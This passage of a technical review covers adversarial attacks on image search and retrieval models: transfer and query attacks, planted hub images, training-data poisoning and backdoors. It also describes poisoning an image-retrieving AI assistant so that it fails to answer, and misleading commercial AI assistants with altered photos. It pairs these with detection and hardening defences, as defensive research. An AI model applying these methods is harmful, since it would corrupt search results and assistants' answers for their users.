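| Surrogate trained on the results | By rank | 69% | 90% | 92% |

Most of the benefit of a surrogate comes from having one at all. A free public network did almost as well as one trained on the engine's own results, without needing that training. The rank-based weights mattered more than the training did, particularly for bird images, where they nearly doubled the success rate. The surrogate's design also mattered, with success on the bird images ranging from 54% with a VGG-16 to 73% with a DenseNet-121.

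### How much damage a few dozen queries can do

The next table gives the full results. The budget was 0.05, or about 13 of 255 brightness levels, and the target was a convolutional network trained on the same kind of pictures. The query counts exclude the 1,111 used to train the surrogate.

| Collection | Recall@1, unaltered | Recall@1, altered | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
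| Stanford Online Products | 0.724 | 0.016 | 90% | 35 |
| In-Shop | 0.642 | 0.008 | 92% | 35 |
| CUB-200 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 69% | 93 |

On Stanford Online Products, the correct product almost never came first after the attack, but it was still among the first 100 results for 47% of queries and among the first 1,000 for 83%. The attack would ruin a shopping search, where few people scroll that far, but it would do much less to stop an investigator willing to look through hundreds of pictures.

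The birds were harder to attack, probably because the collection has about 59 photographs of each species but only about five of each product. Most of the first 16 results for a product therefore show something else even before the attack, and a small shift can replace them. For a bird, the attack has to move the photograph away from a much larger group of pictures of the same species.

Large groups also make the success rate misleading. An attack that replaced all of the first 16 bird photographs with 16 others of the same species would count as a success, although the person searching would notice nothing wrong. QAIR acknowledges this problem and shows an example.

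Raising the query limit from 200 to 1,000 hardly helped the attack. Its success rate rose from 69% to 73% on the birds and from 90% to 92% on the products. The researchers suggest that the surrogate limits the gain, because it does not adapt during the attack and can keep producing unhelpful directions.

### Is the feedback worth its cost?

On the bird images, QAIR's advantage over pure transfer was small. The best of three attacks that never queried the search engine lowered Recall@1 to 0.20, while QAIR lowered it to 0.16, a difference of four out of 100 test images. Recall@32 was almost the same, at 0.75 and 0.76.

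In a newer comparison, a transfer attack succeeded more often than a query-based one. *Visual Inception* (2026) studies attackers who plant pictures among the user images that a shopping assistant stores and later retrieves. An attack computed on several surrogates at once succeeded 71.3% of the time without any queries. An attack that estimated its gradient from similarity scores succeeded 58.3% of the time after 1,000 queries, even though exact scores are more informative than a ranked list. The two figures come from separate test protocols, so the 13-point gap is only approximate. The comparison also leaves out the combined approach, in which feedback corrects a surrogate's direction.

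Transfer attacks from several public encoders are therefore a sensible first test of a system. Feedback from the engine is most useful for pictures on which these attacks fail, provided the engine allows a few dozen searches per picture.

### Why pushing away transfers better than aiming

Two networks trained on similar pictures respond to a perturbation in similar but not identical ways. The difference hinders an untargeted attack much less than a targeted one.

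Suppose descriptors had three numbers, with the original picture at (1, 0, 0) and the target at (0, 1, 0). On the surrogate, a targeted attack moves the picture exactly onto the target. In the search engine's model, the same alteration moves it less far and partly in another direction, to about (0.5, 0.61, 0.61). Its similarity to the original has fallen from 1 to 0.5, which is enough to lose most true matches, so the picture succeeds as an untargeted attack. It fails as a targeted attack because its similarity to the target is only 0.61, and any genuine picture of the target with a similarity of 0.8 will rank above it.

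Hash codes make the target even smaller. With 48 bits and a retrieval threshold of 5, about 1.9 million of the 281 trillion possible codes, or one in 146 million, are close enough to a given target. This leaves a targeted attack little room for error, although the chance of hitting the target by accident is not the same as this fraction, because real codes are not spread evenly. An untargeted attack has far more room because it can land on almost any other code.

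Xiao and Wang measured the difficulty by computing targeted attacks on a ResNet-152 with ImageNet pictures and trying them on a ResNet-50. When the networks were classifiers, about 10% of the attacks transferred. When the networks produced hash codes, fewer than 1% did, although nearly all of the stronger attacks worked on the network used to compute them. A classifier must choose a class, but a hash-based search can return nothing, and many of the altered pictures landed in regions of the hash space with no images nearby.

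Earlier results follow the same pattern. PIRE queries computed on a VGG network still made searches fail on a ResNet, but concealed queries computed on AlexNet and ResNet18 did not work on VGG16.

### Pairs of pictures that transfer more easily

An attack with a low average success rate can still work well for some combinations of carrier and target. Xiao and Wang found that in most successful transfers, the hash codes of the carrier and target were usually 10 to 20 bits apart on the surrogate before the attack. They call these vulnerable pairs. Their main tests counted a pair as vulnerable if its distance was above the retrieval threshold of 5 bits but no more than 18. After the attack, these carriers were on average about 16 bits from their targets on the unknown model, compared with about 25 for other pairs.

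An attacker can find such pairs without contacting the search engine by comparing the surrogate's hash codes. Someone who wants a picture to appear in searches for lamps could go through a thousand photographs and alter only those that the surrogate already places near lamps. A test that pairs carriers and targets at random will therefore understate what a careful attacker can do.

### Tolerance of noise as a guide to transfer

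Xiao and Wang also looked for a way to predict, from the surrogate alone, whether an altered picture will transfer to another model. They suggest that a picture is more likely to transfer if it still works on the surrogate after random noise is added. The idea is that such a picture sits well inside the region that retrieves the target, so it may still be inside if the other model's region is slightly shifted.

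Their attack, Noise-Induced Adversarial Generation (NAG), builds this requirement into the computation:

1. Move the carrier's hash code towards the target's, as in an ordinary targeted attack.
2. In each round, also add random noise to copies of the altered picture, and penalise the attack if the copies are on average outside the retrieval threshold.
3. Repeat this with several noise levels, and keep the version that tolerates the most noise on the surrogate.

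The tests used six networks, each serving in turn as the surrogate and as the unknown model. An attack succeeded if the altered picture retrieved at least 10 images of the target category. The table compares NAG with the standard attack, PGD.

| Surrogate → unknown model | Vulnerable pairs, PGD | Vulnerable pairs, NAG | Other pairs, PGD | Other pairs, NAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 → ResNet101 | 13.6% | 24.5% | 3.6% | 14.4% |
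| ResNet101 → ResNet152 | 12.3% | 22.3% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| ResNet101 → DenseNet161 | 2.4% | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet161 → ResNet152 | 30.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 30 combinations | 11.1% | 16.9% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

Xiao and Wang report an overall improvement of 1.2 to 3 times, though it isn't universal, as the DenseNet161 row shows. The choice of pair matters more than the choice of attack, since even plain PGD did far better on vulnerable pairs than NAG did on the others.

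Noise tolerance was also an imperfect guide to how well an attack transfers. One of the older attacks in the comparison transforms the picture at random in each round and carries momentum from one round to the next. On the surrogate, 70% of its pictures still worked after heavy noise, compared with 12% for PGD. But on vulnerable pairs its transfer rate was 11.6%, hardly better than PGD's.

These attacks could change each colour value by up to 32 of 255 levels, which is often visible. But a retrieval threshold of 5 is strict, and Xiao and Wang expect more attacks to transfer at looser thresholds.

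Even the low rates add up. If each altered picture had a 1.8% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, 100 pictures would give an 84% chance of at least one success.

### Redrawing the picture instead of adding a perturbation

Papers on more recent attacks on hash-based search report much better targeted transfer. *DiffHash* redraws the carrier with an image generator. To test it, Liu and colleagues computed the altered pictures on a ResNet-50 and used them as queries in searches with five other networks. The table gives the mAP for the target's labels. PTA, like P2P, is an older attack that changes pixels directly.

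| Unknown model | Unaltered carrier | P2P | PTA | DiffHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 48.6 | 65.3 |
| ResNet-10 | 7.9 | 9.7 | 46.5 | 65.1 |
| VGG-11 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 45.3 | 67.3 |
| VGG-16 | 6.7 | 9.4 | 45.5 | 61.1 |
| AlexNet | 8.7 | 10.2 | 42.2 | 62.2 |

DiffHash was only slightly less effective against another network than in the white-box setting, where it scored between 61 and 78 with 64-bit codes. One likely reason is that redrawing an image can add real visual features of the target, which every network recognises, whereas a pixel perturbation may exploit a weakness of one network.

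These scores don't show that Xiao and Wang were wrong about the difficulty of targeted transfer. Their measure required an altered picture to come within 5 bits of a category's images, while mAP is based on the ranking of the whole collection and can rise when a picture moves only part of the way towards the target. The comparison may also favour DiffHash, because Liu and colleagues set a limit of 8/255 for the tests but describe no step that keeps DiffHash's pictures within it.

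The results also depend heavily on the collection. With three other hashing methods, DiffHash raised the score on the MS-COCO collection by 23 to 43 points. On NUS-WIDE it gained only 2 to 7 points, because the unaltered carriers there already scored between 54 and 65.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when the tests look identical. *HUANG* (Huang and Shen, 2025) tested another diffusion-based attack on NUS-WIDE, with a hashing method (DPSH) and code length (32 bits) that DiffHash also used. Its unaltered pictures scored 46.4, compared with 65.3 in DiffHash. An attack that scored 60 would therefore be a clear improvement on the unaltered pictures in the first test but worse than them in the second. Papers should always report a targeted success rate together with the score of the unaltered carrier.

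### Transfer between vision-language models

Recent research has turned to models that match pictures with text. Two studies from 2026 tested how well attacks transfer between the same four models. ALBEF and TCL process a picture and a text separately, then combine the results in a third network. The other two are versions of CLIP, one with a vision transformer and one with a convolutional network.

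The SADCA attack, from *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), pushes a picture's descriptor away from those of its own captions and towards those of randomly chosen wrong ones. It also crops, resizes, rotates or otherwise varies the picture in each round, so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact view. *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same combination of pushing and pulling, and starts with a picture that already differs from the original in many layers of the surrogate, not just in the final descriptor.

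Both attacks are untargeted. The table gives the share of pictures from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, for which the search no longer ranked a correct caption first. In each cell, the first figure is for SADCA with a budget of 8/255 and the second for HQA-VLAttack with a budget of 2/255.

| Surrogate | On ALBEF | On TCL | On CLIP (transformer) | On CLIP (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
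| ALBEF | – | 98.5% / 73.0% | 81.1% / 52.2% | 85.4% / 59.6% |
| TCL | 99.6% / 62.9% | – | 78.3% / 52.4% | 86.5% / 55.4% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 87.1% / 25.1% | 87.0% / 24.7% | – | 97.9% / 74.1% |
| CLIP (convolutional) | 49.4% / 20.8% | 55.5% / 22.1% | 77.2% / 62.8% | – |

Attacks transfer best between related models, such as ALBEF and TCL, which have the same design. Success also depends on which model is used as the surrogate. At the smaller budget, attacks computed on ALBEF worked on the transformer version of CLIP twice as often as the reverse. A tester who tries only one surrogate could therefore conclude that a model is much safer than it is.

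The figures overstate the risk to a search engine in one respect, because both attacks also change a word in each caption. With ALBEF as the surrogate, an older attack that changed only the text succeeded against the two versions of CLIP 29% and 33% of the time, compared with 11% and 14% for a plain gradient attack on the image alone with a budget of 8/255. Neither study reports how well its full method works on the image alone. The combined attack is realistic on a marketplace, where sellers write their own titles, but not when someone searches with an altered photograph.

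Much of the progress comes from varying the picture during the attack. With ALBEF as the surrogate, the older SA-AET method succeeded against the transformer version of CLIP 55.6% of the time. Adding more rounds and the block-by-block distortions of the Structure Invariant Attack raised this to 75.7%, close to SADCA's 81.1%. The gain was even larger with CLIP as the surrogate and ALBEF as the target, from 36.6% to 79.0%. A transfer test that uses only the standard gradient attack is therefore out of date.

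A high untargeted success rate is weak evidence that an attacker can control the results. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) argues that published success rates of 60% to 80% for attacks on models that answer questions about pictures combine two different events, a change in the model's answer and the appearance of the content the attacker wanted. For an image search engine, the equivalent mistake would be to count every disrupted search as evidence that an attacker could choose what appears instead.

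### Tests on commercial search engines

QAIR succeeded against Bing Visual Search on 98% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with an average of 33 queries. The perturbation budget was 0.1, twice as large as in the other tests, and allowed changes of about 25 brightness levels. The surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

The attack had to replace all of the first 100 results instead of 16, because Bing's index holds thousands of pictures similar to any query. The new results could still show the same kind of object, and QAIR did not measure how often they did. The 98% is therefore the share of searches whose first 100 results were all replaced, not the share that became useless.

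*DAIR*, by Chen, Lu and colleagues, describes a similar attack reported in the same year. The attack also smooths out the sudden changes in a ranked list and uses a surrogate to choose promising directions. It worked on Bing and on the face search service Face++ with several hundred queries per picture. In one example, an altered picture of a wardrobe made Bing return carpets.

These results are more than five years old. The QAIR team chose Bing because it was the only image search service they could query automatically. Microsoft retired its public Bing Search APIs, which let programs submit searches, on August 11, 2025. *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* (PPC Land, 2025) reports that the shutdown applied to existing customers as well as new ones. An outside researcher probably can't repeat the experiment in its original form, and no one appears to have published an equivalent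 test of a current engine.

Transfer attacks are easier to test because a person can upload the finished pictures by hand. Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, attacked perceptual hashes, the family of copy-finding codes that includes PDQHash. When they tried the altered pictures on four reverse image search engines, the attack was highly successful on TinEye and Bing and moderately successful on Google and Yandex.

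Newer tests suggest that targeted transfer to commercial engines is possible when the target is broad or well known. In the 2025 test described earlier, altered pictures returned hens on four commercial engines. *Laundering AI Authority*, by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, altered pictures in 2026 to mislead commercial AI assistants about what the pictures showed. According to BestHub's *How a Near‑Invisible Image Can Make GPT‑5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 Spread*, the reverse image searches of Google, Bing and Yandex also misidentified the altered pictures, and matched one of Donald Trump to Elon Musk. The attack required no new algorithm. The Trump picture is a single case, so it doesn't establish a success rate. Musk is also an easy target in one respect, because a web index contains a vast number of photographs of him and the altered picture only has to land near some of them.

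## Images planted in the index to appear in other people's searches

Outsiders can plant an image in the index of any search engine that crawls the web or accepts uploads. *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson, 2022) describes a hypothetical attacker who runs a picture-sharing site, alters its pictures and waits for the crawler to collect them. On a marketplace, a seller only has to upload a listing.

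Besides hijacking product searches and spreading upsetting pictures, planted images can carry spam, such as an advertisement that appears in thousands of unrelated searches. Searchers can't protect themselves by being careful about what they search with, because their queries are unaltered.

The attacker has never seen those queries, so a planted image has to lie close to many possible ones at once.

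### Aiming for the centre of a category

*Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows how to find such a position in a system that uses hash codes. Suppose a seller wants a picture to appear in searches for lamps. The older P2P attack copies the code of one randomly chosen lamp image, which may be far from the codes of most other lamp images if that lamp is unusual. Bai and colleagues instead construct an anchor code, the code with the smallest average Hamming distance to those of a sample of lamp images. They set each bit to the majority value in the sample, with ties going to +1.

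| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp A | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Lamp B | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Lamp C | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Anchor code | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The anchor code differs from each lamp's code by 1 bit, for a total distance of 3. Lamp A's code differs from itself by 0 bits and from B's and C's codes by 2 bits each, for a total of 4. If the retrieval threshold is 1 bit, a search with any of the three lamps returns an image with the anchor code, but only a search with A returns an image with A's code.

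The vote always finds the code with the smallest total distance to the lamps' codes. Each bit adds 1 to that total for every lamp whose code has a different value at that position, so choosing the majority value minimizes that bit's contribution. Each bit can be chosen separately because it doesn't affect what the others add.

The attack then moves the picture towards the anchor code by minimising

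−(1/m) hₐ · tanh(α f(x′)), with no colour value changing by more than ε,

where hₐ is the anchor code, m its number of bits, and f(x′) the network's output for the altered picture before the system reduces it to signs. The factor α starts at 0.1, which keeps tanh, the smooth substitute for the sign function, gentle enough to give a useful gradient, and rises to 1 in the later rounds.

Bai and colleagues tested this on a VGG-11 network with 100 pictures per collection, each aimed at a random category other than its own. They computed each anchor code from nine images and used a budget of 0.032, or about 8 brightness levels. The table gives the mAP with 48-bit codes. Except in the last row, a result counts as relevant if it belongs to the target category.

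| Query | ImageNet (100 categories) | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 1.64 | 38.32 |
| Picture with random noise | 1.89 | 38.25 |
| Moved to one image's code (P2P) | 62.50 | 81.40 |
| Moved to the anchor code | 82.31 | 86.80 |
| Unaltered picture, scored on its own category | 67.80 | 82.06 |

The altered pictures retrieved images from the target category more accurately than genuine photographs retrieved images from their own. This is plausible because genuine photographs are scattered around the centre of their category, while the attack aims directly at that centre. On ImageNet, an anchor code computed from only three images was enough to outperform the genuine photographs. The attack also worked on categories absent from the network's training data, though less well, with an mAP of 55.12.

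P2P scored much higher in these tests than in the DiffHash tests described earlier. With 64-bit codes on NUS-WIDE and nearly the same budget, it scored 81.28, compared with 42.5 in the DiffHash tests. The two sets of tests used different networks and pictures, so the low score does not show that matching a single image's code is generally difficult.

*Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing* (2021) criticises the anchor-code attack as slow because it takes about 2,000 rounds per picture. But in Bai and colleagues' own tests, the attack reached an mAP of 70.65 on ImageNet after only 100 rounds.

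These tests used the altered pictures as queries and did not put them in the index. Because the similarity between two images is the same whichever one is the query, the altered pictures would probably also work as planted images if the system uses a fixed threshold. If it returns the nearest K images instead, they would have to compete with thousands of genuine lamp images for those K places. The attack also requires full access to the network.

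### Hubs

Some items lie close to so many queries that a search returns them far more often than their content justifies. These items, called hubs, occur even without an attacker.

High-dimensional search is prone to hubs because an item near the centre of a collection can be closer to most other items than those items are to each other. Suppose each descriptor consists of independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. With two numbers per descriptor, two items are typically 1.8 apart, give or take 0.9, and an item is typically 1.3 from the centre, so many items have neighbours closer than the centre. With 512 numbers, two items are about 32 apart, give or take 1, but each is only about 23 from the centre, so an item at the centre would be the nearest neighbour of practically all the others. Real descriptors form clusters, which weakens the effect, but an item slightly nearer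 the centre still has an advantage in many queries at once.

Cosine similarity ignores distance from the origin, so hubs arise when queries point in similar directions. For descriptors of length 1, the average similarity between the queries and their centre is the square root of the queries' average similarity to one another. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) measured an average similarity of 0.219 between texts in the ImageBind encoder in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*. Its square root is 0.47, close to the 0.454 they measured between captions and their centre. The average similarity between a photograph and its correct caption was only 0.311, so a picture moved close enough to the centre can outrank the right answer for most text searches.

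The attack takes about 100 sample queries, averages their descriptors, and uses the gradient loop to alter any chosen picture, such as an advertisement, so that its descriptor moves towards that average. It requires the encoder but no knowledge of what is in the index. With a budget of 16/255, the altered pictures reached an average similarity of 0.392 to the captions.

In an index of about 5,000 photographs, a single altered picture came first for 21,136 of 25,000 caption searches. The strongest natural hub, an unaltered photograph that matches many unrelated searches, came first for 102. The correct photograph came first in 10.9% of searches, down from 48.4%, but was still among the first ten in 79.8%, down from 81.0%. Each planted picture takes only one place in the results, so a spammer would have to plant several to fill the first page.

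The attack worked less well on searches made with a photograph. On ImageBind, the hub came first in 5.5% of these searches and was among the first ten in 87.7%. The second figure comes from an index of only 200 pictures of birds, so the first ten results covered a twentieth of it. A large index would contain many more close matches to compete with the hub. Zhang and colleagues suggest that photographs are harder to attack because their descriptors lie much closer to one another than to those of texts, so a hub has to come closer to a photograph than to a caption to rank first. A shop that accepts both kinds of query should test both, because a picture that fails as a hub for photographs may still dominate text searches.

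The attack also had some effect on a sample application from Pinecone, a company that sells a database for descriptors. The application used a private variant of CLIP, and the attackers computed the hub on a public one. The hub was among the first five results for 31.7% of photographs, again with the small bird collection. In the text-search tests, hubs transferred only between closely related encoders. Hubs computed on three encoders came first in about 76% of searches on a fourth when one of the three had the same image network as the fourth, and in at most 0.2% otherwise.

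#### Hubs for a single topic

A lamp seller gains little from appearing in searches for horses, so Zhang and colleagues also built hubs from the average of queries on one topic. They sorted the captions into 1,000 groups of similar meaning and aimed each hub at one group. These hubs came first for every caption in their group and for 8.6% of the others. Hubs aimed at captions containing a particular word were less effective, coming first for 28.6% of those captions, but they appeared in fewer unrelated searches and were among the first ten for only 0.7% of captions overall.

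Topic hubs are also harder to suppress. Querybank normalisation, an existing remedy for natural hubs, lowers the score of any item that lies close to many queries in a bank of typical ones. It reduced the share of searches in which a general hub came first from 85.1% to zero. For hubs aimed at a group of captions, the share of searches within the group fell only from 100% to 95.3%, because few queries in the bank concern any one topic. The full version also takes a lot of computation, since the operator has to repeat the calculations whenever the index changes.

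### Scanning an index for hubs

Instead of adjusting scores, an operator can look for hubs and remove them. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe an open-source scanner from Cisco that does this:

1. Run thousands of sample searches, some with randomly chosen items and some with the centres of groups of similar items.
2. Count how often each item appears among the first 20 results, giving more weight to high positions.
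3. Compare each count with the median. The scanner avoids the mean because a few extreme hubs would distort it.
4. Check whether an item's appearances are spread over many unrelated topics, and whether they persist when the queries change slightly.
5. Combine the results into one score and give the highest-scoring items to a person for review.

The researchers tested the scanner on two collections of about 5,000 images, planting ten general hubs in each. They found nine of the ten hubs by reviewing the top 0.2% of items (ten images), and all ten by reviewing the top 0.4%, which also included ten harmless images.

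The scanner did much worse on topic hubs when it searched the whole index at once. The researchers planted ten topic hubs alongside 15 harmless general hubs, and the harmless ones took all ten places on the review list. When they restricted the sample searches to the right topic, the scanner found every topic hub. An operator therefore has to scan topic by topic, starting with the topics that someone would profit from manipulating.

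Habler and colleagues also scanned a million ordinary text passages to estimate the number of false alarms. Reviewing the top 0.1% would mean checking 1,000 passages, but all of them scored below 10, while the planted hubs in the earlier tests scored 13 to 17. This gap is encouraging, but the scores come from different collections, and the researchers did not report planting hubs among the million passages.

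The detection rates may not hold for altered photographs. The paper's method optimises a hub's descriptor directly, whereas a real attacker can alter a picture only by a limited amount and may not get its descriptor as close to the centre. A hub farther from the centre would appear in fewer searches and stand out less. The scanner has also not been tested against attackers who know how it works. They could plant several weaker hubs instead of one strong one.

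### Changing which people appear in the results

A planted image can cause harm even if it is relevant to the search. Ghosh and colleagues studied a search engine designed to show a fair mix of people. It first finds pictures that match a text query, and then a second program, developed by researchers at Shopify, moves up pictures of people who look different from those already in the list. The second program has no information about anyone's race or gender and relies entirely on descriptors.

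The index held 8,692 photographs, each showing one person: 5,216 light-skinned men, 2,536 light-skinned women, 714 dark-skinned men and 226 dark-skinned women. The attackers did not know which model or reordering program the search engine used. They trained a network to alter photographs by at most 10 brightness levels so that a separate demographic classifier would put people in the wrong group. They counted on the same changes also misleading the reordering program.

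The researchers ran three searches: "Tennis Player", "Person eating Pizza" and "Person at table". They estimated the attention each picture receives, giving 36% to the first result and less to each one below it. Their score is the percentage change in attention for light-skinned men minus the change for the group that fared worst. It was about 30 points when the attackers altered 20% of the pictures relevant to a search, and over 50 points for some list lengths when they altered all of them. The overall relevance of the results changed by at most 0.7%, so an operator monitoring only relevance would not have noticed the attack.

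Light-skinned men gained and dark-skinned people lost, whichever group the attackers disguised. Suppose eight light-skinned and four dark-skinned people match a search, and the light-skinned people rank higher on relevance. If the program gives each group its fair share of the first six places, dark-skinned people should get two.

- If two of the dark-skinned people look light-skinned to the program, it counts only two dark-skinned people among the twelve and reserves one place for them.
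- If four of the light-skinned people look dark-skinned, the program reserves four places for a group of eight. It gives them to the most relevant members of that group, who are all light-skinned.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The score compares light-skinned men with whichever group did worst, so randomly reshuffling a short list would tend to produce a positive score. The study used only three searches and did not test a public search engine. Controlling 20% of the relevant pictures would be hard for a popular query on a large engine, though much easier for a rare one. In the pizza search, half of the relevant pictures was only about 35 images.

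### Misleading assistants that retrieve pictures

Planted images can also displace the useful records that an image-retrieving AI assistant needs for its answers. *FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on a store of 481,782 pictures with text. The attacker could submit only pictures, which the system captioned itself. The attack was designed to keep those captions accurate, so a planted record looks like a correctly described but irrelevant picture.

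In one example, the assistant correctly identified a plant as *Vitis labrusca*, a grape species, when it had the original records, but answered "Unknown" after the attack. The attacker only prevents the correct answer and doesn't choose what the assistant says instead.

The researchers planted three images for each question and let the assistant read three records. They measured success only on questions that the assistant answered correctly with the original records but incorrectly without retrieval. The attack succeeded on an average of 77.6% of these questions. In a version with fewer planted images, 75 images served 25 categories of question, and the average success rate was 51.6%. Over all 1,000 questions in the main test, accuracy fell from 30.4% to 17.2%, about the same as the 17.4% the assistants scored without retrieval.

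The attack depended on the computed changes, since the same pictures never reached the first three results when they were unaltered or had only random noise added. In one configuration, at least one planted image was always among the three records, but the success rate rose from 22.8% with one planted image to 95.2% with three. An attacker would therefore need to plant more images if the assistant read more records, provided the extra records included useful ones.

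Ordinary processing did not reliably stop the attack. Of 100 successful cases, 95 still succeeded after a slight blur, 93 after JPEG compression (quality 85), and 74 after the pictures were shrunk to 90% and enlarged again.

The main limitation is that the attacker needs full access to the retrieval model's image encoder and to the model that writes the captions. When Ju and colleagues tried the images on a different retrieval model, a planted image reached the first three results for only about 3% of questions. Searching with several rewordings of each question and combining the results lowered the average success rate to 60.1%.

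### Corrupting the training data instead

The operator can undo the damage from a planted image by deleting it from the index, because planting it does not change the model. An attacker who gets altered pictures into the training data can change the model itself. Deleting those pictures from the index does not reverse that change, so the operator has to retrain the model.

*Clean Image May be Dangerous* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on hash-based search. The attacker picks an ordinary photograph, such as one of a dog, and a category that it should wrongly retrieve. The attacker then alters a few training pictures from that category, leaving their labels correct. During training, the altered pictures shift the model's parameters in the same direction as the dog photograph would if it were labelled with the chosen category. Afterwards, anyone who searches with the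 unaltered dog photograph gets pictures from that category.

The attacker computes the changes using a surrogate model trained on images collected by querying the search engine. The table gives the success rates for an attacker who knows the target network's design but not its parameters, and who has collected 10% or 20% as many images as the target was trained on. An attack counts as successful if more than 30% of the first 40 results belong to the chosen category.

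| Hashing method | Collection | Altered training pictures | Success, 10% collected | Success, 20% collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQ | CIFAR-10 | 100 (0.25%) | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| CSQ | ImageNet (100 categories) | 65 (0.05%) | 78.2% | 66.3% |
| DPN | CIFAR-10 | 100 (0.25%) | 54.5% | 78.4% |
| DPN | ImageNet (100 categories) | 65 (0.05%) | 82.6% | 89.8% |

Without the attack, the rate was below 2%. The model's mAP on ordinary searches changed by at most 0.6 points, so a routine quality check would not reveal the problem. The attack was much weaker on two network designs the attacker had not used as surrogates, succeeding in 16% to 36% of cases.

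Li and colleagues' method also affects only searches that use photographs the attacker has chosen, but it can reach people who search with an untouched copy of a popular picture. An older method, *BadHash* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), can affect any query, but only if someone has added a hidden pattern to the query picture, so it suits an attacker who controls the query.

A marketplace that trains its encoder on its own listings, as Mercari does, is open to both routes, because a seller's upload can enter the index immediately and the training data later. Its operator should record which listings were used to train each version of the model. If altered pictures are discovered later, the operator can then tell whether deleting them is enough.

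## Detecting altered images and hardening the retrieval model

An operator who suspects that people are submitting altered pictures can detect them without changing the retrieval model, which takes little more than a second pass through the network for each picture. The operator can also retrain the model so that small changes to a picture move its descriptor less, but this takes computing time and reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. A third option is to obtain a mathematical guarantee, which takes thousands of passes per picture.

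### Three checks on a hash code

Xiao and colleagues' 2023 detector for hash-based search uses three checks, each designed to detect a trace that attacks leave. The operator sets a threshold for each check using ordinary images, then rejects any image that fails at least one check.

The distance check averages the Hamming distance from a picture to its top results, and mainly catches untargeted attacks. An ordinary photograph of a lamp has a code within a few bits of those of other lamps, but if an attack flips every bit, the new code is usually far from every code in the index. With 64-bit codes and many categories, the flipped code differs from any other category's code by 32 bits on average, and by 20 to 44 bits in 99.7% of cases. This calculation assumes that all pictures in a category share one code, which is only approximately true of real models. The check can also flag an unaltered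 picture that resembles nothing in the index.

The quantisation check catches targeted attacks. The network outputs a number between −1 and +1 for each bit, and the system then keeps only the sign. The quantisation loss is the total gap between these numbers and the final bits. For example, a picture with the outputs (0.9, −0.8, 0.7, −0.95) has the code (+1, −1, +1, −1) and a loss of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.65. A targeted attack keeps pushing the outputs towards the target code even after all the signs match, so its loss ends up close to zero. Ordinary pictures rarely have a loss that low, so the operator can reject any picture that does. About 60% of untargeted attacks also produce a loss this low.

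The denoising check compares the network's outputs for a picture and for a slightly blurred copy. Blurring removes the fine detail that most perturbations depend on, so it changes the outputs for an altered picture more than those for an ordinary one. Targeted attacks are harder to catch this way because blurring tends to weaken them less.

The table shows the share of altered pictures that the detector missed when the operator accepted false alarms on 5% of ordinary pictures. The attacker knew the retrieval model but not the detector, and had a perturbation budget of 8/255.

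| Collection | Untargeted, blur check only | Untargeted, all three | Targeted, blur check only | Targeted, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 26.9% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.8% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| MS-COCO | 0% | 0% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| NUS-WIDE | 0.2% | 0% | 4.3% | 1.3% |

These are good detection rates, but a 5% false alarm rate is high for a public service. If users submit a million searches a day and 1,000 of them are attacks, a detector that catches 99% of attacks flags 990 of them along with about 50,000 innocent searches. Only about 2% of the alarms are then real. An operator should therefore not block an account because of one alarm. Searching with the blurred copy instead does little harm when the alarm is false.

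The quantisation check requires hash codes. Operators of systems that compare ordinary descriptors can check for planted images with the hub scanner from Habler and colleagues.

### Attackers who know about the checks

Xiao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the detector worked and tried to pass all three checks at once. These attackers had a budget of 32/255, four times as large. The table gives the share of their pictures that the detector caught.

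| Collection | Blur check only, 10% false alarms | All three, 10% false alarms | All three, 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4% | 95.6% | 97.9% |
| ImageNet | 2.2% | 88.2% | 91.8% |
| MS-COCO | 0.4% | 46.5% | 67.4% |
| NUS-WIDE | 0.6% | 62.0% | 79.0% |

The combination works better than the blur check because a picture that an attacker changes to pass the quantisation check tends to fail one of the other two. At the attackers' best setting, the detection rate fell to about 40%, but only about 45% of attempts produced a picture that met the attackers' goals. If the detection rate applies to those pictures, roughly 27% of all attempts met the goals and escaped detection.

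The detector makes attacks harder but doesn't stop them all. On MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE, it missed at most 1.3% of the altered images from attackers who knew nothing about it. When attackers knew about the detector, it missed 54% and 38% respectively, with 10% false alarms. The same people designed the detector and these attacks, and an outsider with more time might find a better way to balance the three goals.

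### Cleaning every picture before the search

An operator can skip detection and clean every picture by resizing it, blurring it or resaving it as a JPEG before computing the descriptor. The indexed pictures need the same treatment, or ordinary queries may match them less well.

Cleaning images largely defeats attacks that are not designed to withstand it. Halving the size of the altered queries largely defeated PIRE, as did JPEG compression for the standard attack on DINOv2. Compression helped little against the Structure Invariant Attack, which is designed to withstand distortion, but blurring restored most of the search accuracy.

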